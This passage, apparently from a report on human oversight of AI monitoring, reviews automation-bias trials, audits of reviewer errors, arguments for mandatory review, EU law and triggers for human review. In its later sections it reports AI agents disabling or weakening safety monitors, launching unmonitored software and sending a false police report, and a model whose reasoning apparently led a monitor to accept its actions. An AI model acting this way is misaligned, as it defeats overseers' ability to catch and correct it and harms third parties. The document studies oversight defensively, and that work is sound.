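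A trial with a real language model found a smaller effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group received ordinary ChatGPT-4o advice on six written cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group given the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after statistical adjustment.

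That average probably understates the effect of reading bad advice. Three of the six cases contained no planted error, and if both groups of physicians did equally well on those, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent did.

In monitoring, false reassurance is the worst kind of bad advice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists review 758 mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught before and caught 16 they had missed, for a net loss of 23. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. The two readers changed their assessment from suspicious to clear 66 and 102 times, but from clear to suspicious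 only two and four times.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set the AI to be about as cautious as a radiologist in ordinary screening, and it shifted the readers towards that level of caution. Sparing 71 healthy women a recall is a benefit, and a hospital might think the trade-off worthwhile. A safety team could make a similar trade-off without having decided to.

Shi and colleagues tested the task closest to monitoring an agent. In one set of tests, unaided committees correctly judged 89.7 per cent of unsafe agent plans. The figure was 81.2 per cent with one form of AI assistance and 84.9 per cent with another, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Across all the questions, committees that saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6 per cent of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7 per cent without assistance. They did better on the questions Sonnet had got right,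 which hid much of the loss in the overall average. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments on whether a person and an AI system do better together than apart. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

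Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was stronger alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people alone identified 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When the researchers who ran that experiment tested bird classification instead, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

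More capable models have not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks, so the analysis is better treated as support for the 2024 result than as a replacement.

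These findings do not show that human review makes monitoring worse. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, so a person who wrongly overruled the AI lowered the score. If a safety reviewer can add flags but cannot cancel the machine's, the reviewer's mistakes can add false alarms but cannot remove a correct flag. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though its comparison was exploratory. It would therefore make sense for a developer to have the reviewer check something the software can't, such as whether the agent had permission, rather than repeat the software's reading of the transcript.

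### When real problems are rare

People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. One reason is *vigilance loss*, the decline in attention during long periods of watching for something that seldom happens. Another is that someone who expects nearly every case to be harmless will want stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

The mammograms in Al-Bazzaz's study came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists who first read them caught 61 per cent of the cancers and recalled about 2 per cent of the healthy women. In the experiment, where half of the women had cancer, radiologists working without AI caught 81 per cent of the cancers and recalled 33 per cent of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually sensed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were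 different radiologists, and those in the experiment could not see earlier scans.

Real problems could be much rarer in AI monitoring. In the invented example of ten million sessions, the first monitor missed only ten problems in the roughly 9.9 million sessions it cleared. Someone who read 100 of those sessions every working day would come across a missed problem about once in 40 years. Nobody could stay alert under those conditions, and even an alert person reading at random would almost never find problems that rare.

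The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare failures. Operators also get less practice at the job itself, so their skills may have faded by the time they have to step in, usually when the situation is difficult or out of the ordinary.

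Better automation can make this worse. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates, a Harvard researcher on patient safety, worried that people will watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Shin argues that the overseers most likely to trust an accurate system are the least able to recover what it leaves out. If a safety team's staff see only the few cases that an automated investigator rates as serious, they may forget what ordinary agent behaviour looks like and find it harder to recognise when something is wrong.

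### A paired-error audit

A developer can check whether its human reviewers catch what its software misses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a method for hospitals that want to use a language model as a second opinion. Each clinician records a diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. The model receives the same information and must stay unchanged during the audit. Assessors then score both answers against a standard they chose in advance and sort each case by who was wrong: neither, only the clinician, only the model, or both.

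Their worked example has 1,000 invented cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8 per cent of them, the model alone in 6 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5 per cent overall and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The overlap in the example is about twice that, so the hospital should not assume independence.

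Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the figure expected if errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. Even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000, because smaller samples leave too much uncertainty.

Independence of errors may also be the wrong test for a safety team to apply to a human reviewer. In the worked example, the correlation between the clinician's errors and the model's is only about 0.1, and the clinician is right in 80 per cent of the cases the model gets wrong. That clinician is well worth having as a reviewer, even though the pair would fail the independence test. A developer could instead measure how many of the machine's misses the person catches.

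That question needs far fewer cases. A monitor with a 10 per cent miss rate would miss about 30 of 300 confirmed incidents. In the earlier example, the reviewer who judges separately would catch about 17 of those 30, while the one who defers would usually catch none or one. The audit should also include harmless sessions, since a reviewer who flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

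Amoei and colleagues would then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because clinicians who do well alone may defer to the model once they see its answer. They would audit again after any significant update and send disagreements to a second clinician who has not been involved. Their framework is conceptual, and they know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases. They also accept that people and machines miss some of the same things. In breast screening, for instance, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

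### Conditions for a real review

An audit can reveal that reviewers are deferring, but the developer still has to arrange the work so that they can judge for themselves. Reviewers first need raw evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking facts in AI-written text. People relied too much on an AI system when they were shown its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was better placed when they saw only the search results and evidence. In the borrowed login case, the reviewer would similarly see the agent's commands and the server's log without the investigator's conclusion. Software may still have to choose which parts of a long record to display, so the reviewer needs to be able to open the rest.

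Some developers might prefer to keep the verdict and add a warning about its reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 physicians. ChatGPT-5.1's advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The ratings came from three other language models, so such a warning may work well when those models spot the error but could reassure the reviewer when they make the same one.

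Reviewers should also record a judgement before they see the machine's verdict, although the evidence that this improves decisions is weaker than one might expect. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Clinicians who heard from the AI first did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians who weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence.

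Those results concern overall performance, though, and a team can do well overall while catching fewer of the machine's errors. An early judgement also gives the developer a record of what the reviewer thought unaided, which shows how often people change their minds and whether they were right to. The machine's judgement must also be independent of the reviewer's. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from the same trial, in which the AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered second and 3 per cent when it answered first. An automated investigator that reads a reviewer's notes before reaching its own verdict might likewise repeat the reviewer's conclusions.

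Reviewers need enough time, and Gaube and colleagues include this in their framework, but none of these experiments varied how long reviewers had. Al-Bazzaz's readers averaged 13 seconds per exam with AI and 21 seconds without it. They also missed more cancers with AI, but this does not show that haste was the cause. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts, a reviewer who runs out of time should stop the agent by default instead of clearing it.

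The evidence that relevant skill helps is better, although it comes from comparing people who already differed in experience. Besides Dratsch's results, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers of brain scans who were shown some false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable in both cases. The physicians' 20 hours of training on AI did not protect them from bad advice, so a developer should probably look for reviewers who know the agents' work well, such as engineers who understand the code and its permissions.

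The reviewer also needs the power to refuse. Gaube and colleagues argue that intervention requires both an understanding of the problem and control over the system. The experiments did not test what happens without that power, because participants could nearly always overrule the machine and nobody's project suffered if they did. A developer can check its own records for how often reviewers order work to stop, how often a manager reverses the order, and whether reviewers still give it when a deadline is close.

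Finally, the developer can plant test cases by mixing known problems in with the ordinary alerts. If one alert in 1,000 is real, someone who reads 50 a day will see a real problem about once every four working weeks. With 20 planted cases added to every 1,000 alerts, that person would see a real or planted problem about once a day. Dratsch's experiment and both physician trials used planted errors to measure deference, but did not test whether planting cases keeps people alert over months of work. Al-Bazzaz's results suggest that reviewers who see more problems would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

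In some of the planted cases, the developer should show reviewers a real problem that the machine investigator has wrongly labeled harmless. This tests whether they would overrule the investigator, whereas an obvious problem with no verdict attached tests only whether they are paying attention.

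## The case for and against mandatory human review

A developer could arrange good human review and still let staff skip it when they are busy. Under a *fixed requirement*, a person must examine the evidence for certain signals before anyone closes the case or lets the action go ahead, regardless of the software's confidence or the deadline. The four main arguments for such a requirement do not all support the same rule.

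### A loop cannot measure its own misses

1. A reviewer can estimate how many problems it misses only by comparing its verdicts with something that doesn't make the same mistakes.
2. A closed loop contains nothing of that kind.
3. A person would supply the comparison.
4. Therefore, high-stakes review should include a person.

The argument's claim about closed loops is hard to dispute. Suppose a monitor flags 10 sessions out of 1,000 and every other model in the loop agrees with it. The models would produce the same record whether the other 990 sessions were all harmless or 30 of them contained a problem that every model missed. The developer could not find out which was true by analyzing that record further.

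Human reviewers may be less accurate than the machines they check. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than people do. They then ask those people to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

For measuring how many problems a monitor misses, though, a second reviewer's accuracy matters less than whether the reviewer and the monitor make different mistakes. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. A developer can similarly have the second reviewer examine the same cases separately, and have investigators discard the false alarms. The share of the reviewer's remaining finds that the monitor also caught is an estimate of the monitor's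 catch rate.

Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of problems. If the second reviewer is the similar machine from the earlier example, with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.64 between its misses and the monitor's, the developer will estimate that the monitor misses only 3.6 per cent. With a person who misses 30 per cent of problems, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the monitor's, the estimate would be 8 per cent. At the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured, however, using the same person would give an estimate of 1.9 per cent, which is less accurate than the estimate from the similar machine.

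The argument for human review depends on people making different mistakes from the software, which a developer has to test. Server logs can provide part of the evidence for comparing their mistakes, but someone still has to judge whether an unusual action was acceptable. Even if the mistakes do differ, the argument supports regular audits more than having a person review every decision.

### Some harms cannot be undone

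1. Nobody can take back some of the things an agent might do, such as publishing private data.
2. A check that comes after the action cannot prevent harm of this kind.
3. A person would stop some harmful actions that the software would allow.
4. Therefore, actions that could do irreversible harm should wait for a person's approval.

The objection that people are too slow applies to reviewing actions after they happen. In OpenAI's September incident, about 18 minutes passed before a person started to review the alert, and an agent can publish a file in less than a second. If an action has to wait for approval, a slow reviewer causes harm only if the delay itself is harmful. Software that is blocking an attack in progress, for example, should not have to wait.

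A more serious problem is that the person may approve the harmful action too. Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, examines human oversight in Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* using a formula that American courts often apply to negligence. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. For a human reviewer, the formula needs another term, because the review prevents only the share of harms, c, that the reviewer would actually stop. The review is then worth its cost if

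B < c × P × L

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, an expected loss of $500, and a review costs $100. A reviewer who would stop half of the harmful actions saves $250 per review on average, so the review is worthwhile. A reviewer who usually accepts the software's verdict and would stop only a tenth of them saves $50 on average, which is less than the review costs.

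Htin also describes cases in which c would be close to zero. If a hospital buys a tool because it finds patterns that doctors can't see in scans, a doctor can't check those findings by looking at the scan. A reviewer could have the same problem with a monitor that reads a model's internal activations, unless they have other evidence about what the agent did.

If the possible loss is large enough, even a poor reviewer will pass this test. But the formula leaves out the extra risks that other staff may take because they believe a person is checking.

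### Someone must answer for the decision

1. When a decision could do serious harm, someone must answer for it.
2. Software cannot face the consequences of a bad decision.
3. Therefore, a person must make the decision.

The argument shows that a person must be responsible, but not that this person has to be the reviewer. An executive can answer for a decision that software made, just as a factory owner can answer for an injury caused by one of the factory's machines.

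Making the reviewer responsible can also be unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver was supposed to watch its systems and take over in an emergency. According to Htin, the car failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver was inattentive, but that inattention is also an example of vigilance loss.

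Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed its users, and so did the police chief, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the decision to use a system with that record was not theirs.

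An engineer on call at an AI company could end up in the same position. If she clears a critical alert based on an automated summary and the agent then does damage, the log will record her name beside the decision, but probably not who set the alert threshold, who decided how many cases she had to handle that night, or who left her without access to the server's records.

A better rule would assign responsibility at several levels. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time oversight*, in which someone corrects or stops individual outputs, *systemic oversight*, in which someone watches the overall pattern and can retrain or redesign the system, and *compliance oversight*, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Under a rule with several levels, the engineer would be responsible for how carefully she examined the evidence, and a named executive for whether the review process gave her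 a reasonable chance of being right.

### Optional checks get dropped

1. Review takes time, and the cost falls on a team with a deadline.
2. Its main benefit is harm that does not happen, which is easy to overlook.
3. A team that can choose whether to review will therefore tend to skip it when it is under the most pressure.
4. Therefore, someone outside the team should make the review compulsory in advance.

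The other arguments give reasons to involve a person, but only this one explains why the review should be mandatory. It is a claim about how organisations behave, and Elish provides some evidence for it in her account of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Managers had told workers to test the plant's valves in a way that cut corners to save time and money. They had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage eventually set off the accident.

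OpenAI's June alert is more ambiguous because nothing in the company's published account shows that a deadline influenced the on-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop. A rule requiring a pause would have helped whatever their reason. But rules also need enforcement, as the unmonitored software launched by OpenAI's agents showed.

A team under pressure can also obey the rule without doing the review, by having someone click "confirm". This leads to Green's main objection, that requiring human review can make a bad system look acceptable. He examined 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about controversial tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they required and compared each approach with research on how people use algorithms.

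| Approach | Documents | Green's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | A token human role may be enough to escape the rule |
| Keep human discretion | 14 | People often overrule algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and the proposed aids, such as explanations, may not help |

Green concluded that the vast majority of the evidence indicates people cannot reliably do the oversight that policies requiring human review expect. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and shift blame from the officials who adopt an algorithm to the staff who use it.

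Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. The court allowed judges to consult a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, which is exactly what worried the court.

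A developer could make the same mistake by keeping a monitor with a poor record because a person reads every critical alert. If that person usually agrees with the monitor, the review helps the developer defend the monitor without making it safer.

Green's evidence does not settle the question for AI monitoring. Much of it comes from experiments on predictions and from decisions about defendants, and all of it predates today's language models. He found his policy documents through searches, so they are not a representative sample of policies worldwide. Much of the harm he describes comes from people overruling good recommendations, as when judges detained defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. A safety reviewer who can stop an agent but cannot cancel an automatic stop has less room to make that kind of mistake. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in which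 staff corrected many of the tool's errors.

He also doesn't think governments should leave algorithms to run alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could proceed only if the public approved the plan. An AI company could similarly measure how many problems its reviewers catch and have an outside body examine the results before the company relied on those reviewers.

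*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might check such claims, with methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists and has a stop button, but it takes a test to find out whether the reviewer would press it in time. A fixed requirement that regulators enforce only with a checklist is therefore likely to produce the token review that Green describes.

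### An automatic check instead

Some of these arguments support any independent check, human or not. A fixed rule, such as the login check described earlier, doesn't get tired and costs little to run. An automatic stop can act within seconds at any hour. Both work only for dangers that someone foresaw, so an agent may still do something harmful that breaks no rule.

Adding a person to an automatic system does not always make it safer, as the accident at Three Mile Island shows. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the plant's water supply. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that there was too much water and turned off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours,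 and over a third of its uranium core melted.

A journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. Elish thinks this judgement leaves out too much. The control room had no direct indicator of one critical water level, although the automatic system was receiving that information, so the operators could intervene but lacked the evidence to do it well.

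The best-known example in favor of human review is from the Soviet Union. On 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and the usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warning. Petrov later said that he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He used knowledge that the warning system lacked, and the ability to do this is one of the main reasons for involving a person.

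However, this one success is weak evidence that people are reliable. An officer who recognised only half of all false alarms would have had an even chance of getting this one right. The episode is also no evidence that Petrov would have recognised a real attack. Since the United States never launched one, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had a perfect record. People also remember the case because it ended well.

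The on-call staff who let OpenAI's run continue in June also decided that a warning did not justify drastic action, and they were wrong. The value of human review therefore depends not only on reviewers' willingness to doubt a machine, but also on whether their doubts are usually correct and what happens when they are not.

The harm from believing a false alarm also differs greatly between these cases. In 1983 it might have contributed to a nuclear war, so someone had to be able to question the warning before anyone acted. At an AI company, it usually stops a training run for an hour. It would therefore be sensible to let software stop the work immediately and to require a person to examine the evidence before the work resumes. This avoids much of the problem with slow reviewers and leaves the riskier decision, whether to resume, to a person. It is less suitable where stopping is itself dangerous,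 as it could be if the AI system were helping to run a hospital or a power grid.

### What existing laws require

Some laws already require human involvement in automated decisions, but they apply in different circumstances and demand different things.

| Rule | What triggers it | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Oversee it, with the means to understand, override and stop it |
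| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | A match from certain remote biometric identification systems | At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision by software alone that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone | Take part in the decision, unless an exception applies |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | A user's complaint about an online platform's moderation decision | Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint |
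| US policy on nuclear weapons | Carrying out a president's decision to use them | Take positive action to carry it out |

The AI Act comes closest to the conditions for a real review. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits and interpret their output. Those people must also be able to disregard the output, halt the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. But being aware of a bias doesn't prevent it, and the general rule doesn't require anyone to examine each output.

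The rule is stricter for biometric systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate, so a second check could be especially useful in police work.

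None of these duties under Article 14 applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

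Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

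In practice, much depends on what counts as a decision by software alone. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked the company for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but would not reveal how much weight it gave each factor. It said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

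The CJEU rejected that defence. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges held that if a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, calculating it is an automated decision. If only the bank's final step counted, companies could avoid the law by describing the score as preparation, and the bank would usually be unable to explain the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

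The law is still changing. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move Article 22 of the GDPR away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the idea. Article 22 remained in force in the EU in September 2026, according to Eduverse's legal compilation *Automated individual decision-making*, but the United Kingdom has replaced it in its own GDPR. *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the British text, which treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". That should make a token sign-off harder to defend, although courts and regulators will still have to decide what counts as meaningful.

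Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may let software remove a post and must involve qualified staff only if the user complains. In the US defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared it to be policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration does not specify how the person taking that action should check what a machine reports.

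Most of these rules protect people affected by decisions, such as borrowers, job applicants and users of online platforms. They do not govern an AI laboratory's internal safety alerts. If an automated investigator decides that an agent's use of a colleague's login was harmless, none of the rules in the table would ordinarily require a person to look at the case. Article 22 might apply if an alert led software to act in a way that seriously affected a customer, but it would protect the customer from that action rather than the public from the agent.

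Other EU rules do apply to developers of the most advanced models, who must notify the European Commission about these models and assess and mitigate any systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. They could affect how a company monitors its agents, but they do not require human review of particular alerts. Htin mentions a Californian proposal that would go further by requiring human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure.

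For now, a rule on internal safety alerts would mostly have to come from the developer or from new legislation. Whoever writes it could borrow the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. By that reasoning, if an automated investigator's verdict determines the outcome of nearly every case, the verdict is the real decision and the review is machine-only, even if a person formally signs off.

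## Choosing which signals must go to a person

A developer that writes its own rule has to decide which signals the rule covers. People can read only a tiny share of what monitors produce, so each review should be likely to save more than it costs. By that standard, a person should review a machine's verdict when

e·q·L > C + f·D + W

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that the machine's verdict is a harmful mistake | 1 in 10,000 |
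| q | Chance that a person would correct the mistake | 60% |
| L | Loss if nobody corrects it | $10 million |
| C | Cost of the review itself | $50 |
| f | Chance that the person wrongly overturns a sound verdict | 2% |
| D | Cost of wrongly overturning it | $1,000 |
| W | Cost of the delay | $100 |

The left side is the average loss a review prevents, in this example 0.0001 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $600. The right side is the average cost of the review, $50 + 0.02 × $1,000 + $100, or $170. A person should therefore look at the case. This is the negligence formula from the previous section with the burden split into three parts. Two of them, the reviewer's mistakes and the delay, are easy to forget.

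If the possible loss were only $100,000, the review would save $6, and the developer should leave the case to software. If the loss is $10 million but the reviewer corrects only 5 per cent of mistakes, the review saves $50 and also fails the test. The developer should then improve the review rather than drop it, because the danger is as great as before. With these costs, the review pays for itself once the reviewer corrects more than 17 per cent of mistakes.

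### The loop estimates its own error rate

A developer can time its reviews, count how often reviewers wrongly overrule the software, and measure q by planting known problems. Measuring e is much harder. The usual sources are the monitor's own risk score and the record of its past mistakes, which includes only those that somebody found.

Suppose an automated investigator estimates e at 1 in 100,000 for one type of case when the true figure is 1 in 10,000. By that estimate, a review costs $170 and prevents an average of $60 in losses, so the developer stops reviewing those cases. Skipping 100,000 reviews saves the developer $17 million. But the investigator makes ten harmful mistakes in those cases, and a reviewer would have corrected six of them, preventing $60 million in losses.

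The error is also likely to be largest where it matters most. A monitor that does not recognise a certain kind of misconduct will give it a low risk score. If that score is close to zero, lowering the threshold a little won't send the case to a person.

A developer therefore needs some triggers that send a case to a person whatever its score. The best ones depend on facts that simple software can check, such as whether an agent is about to send a file outside the company. They should cover cases where the possible loss is large or where the developer has particular reason to distrust the machine's estimate of e.

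### Irreversible actions

An agent can do permanent harm by publishing private data, deleting the only copy of a file, moving money or contacting someone outside the company. On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). A rule that held every message to a public authority until a person approved it could have stopped the report, regardless of how a monitor had rated it.

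When OpenAI decides which dangerous capabilities to prepare for, it gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The same reasoning about irreversibility applies to a single action by an agent.

The list of actions is hard to write. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup, and an agent may send thousands of ordinary requests to outside servers every day. The developer can exempt destinations and file stores it has already checked, but each exemption may turn out to be a mistake. An agent could also cause permanent harm through a series of steps that each look reversible, so the developer will need to revise the list after incidents and near misses.

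### Changes to monitoring or permissions

Weakening a monitor can do more damage than most single mistakes because it hides later mistakes. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 real problems and someone switches it off, it misses all 100 instead of 10.

Software can detect such a change by comparing the monitor's settings before and after, without judging the agent's motives. This is useful because the motives may look innocent. OpenAI explains that in one of the October cases, the agent had interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to security alerts. Entre Líneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the other, a different system had warned the agent not to disable the monitor. A warning that an agent can ignore is too weak, so the software should hold the change until a person approves it.

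The same trigger should cover any change that gives an agent more access or lets it edit its own records. Reducing an agent's access can usually go ahead without approval, but reducing a monitor's access needs approval because it leaves the monitor with less evidence. The rule should apply whether a person or an agent proposes the change. The person who approves a change should not belong to the team whose work the monitor is slowing down.

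### Training and release decisions

Developers make few decisions about whether to continue a major training run or release a model, and each one affects a great deal of later work. The time people spend reviewing these decisions is tiny compared with what is at stake.

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to meet the standard of a full safety case, but acknowledges that AI safety cases may not match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Raj reports that any OpenAI research job involving agents must now have an approved safety case.

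Such a document doesn't ensure that a person has judged the evidence. If models run the tests, choose the results and write the argument, the person who signs it may only be approving a summary. The rule should therefore specify what that person sees, including some evidence that did not come from the developer's models.

Some smaller decisions should also go to a person, such as raising an alert threshold or replacing a monitor. OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express. Reaching such a threshold would be a good reason to involve a person, because automated test results may no longer show how the model behaves outside tests.

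### Behaviour of a new kind

A monitor's record on familiar cases is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. But if the monitor picks out the unfamiliar cases, the developer is still relying on its judgement. A simpler rule could require human review the first time an agent uses a given tool, connects to a given server or exchanges messages with other agents. A rule covering messages between agents would have applied to what an OpenAI team saw in May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

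With a new model, almost everything happens for the first time, so this trigger could produce far too many cases. Software could group similar events and show a person one or two from each group. The grouping would need occasional checks, because the software might group a dangerous event with a harmless one.

Amoei and colleagues recommend a similar trigger for hospitals that use language models. Their reviewers would concentrate on rare, atypical or urgent cases. They would also check cases where the model cites sources that do not support its claims, accepts an unsafe assumption, or gives different answers when asked the same question again. Inconsistency is fairly easy to measure in a safety monitor, because it can examine the same transcript several times.

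Users can also draw attention to problems that a monitor has not flagged. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company used this signal to choose conversations for closer inspection, but AI judges inspected them. Some of the reported violations seemed imperceptible to users, so a trigger based on mood would tend to miss them.

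### Disagreement between monitors

Comparing two monitors that examine different evidence can reveal mistakes in either one. Diario TI reports that METR found an example in an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. A monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not. The model's justifications may have led the monitor to accept the actions. If Anthropic had run the monitor both ways and sent disagreements to a person, about half of the actions would have needed human review.

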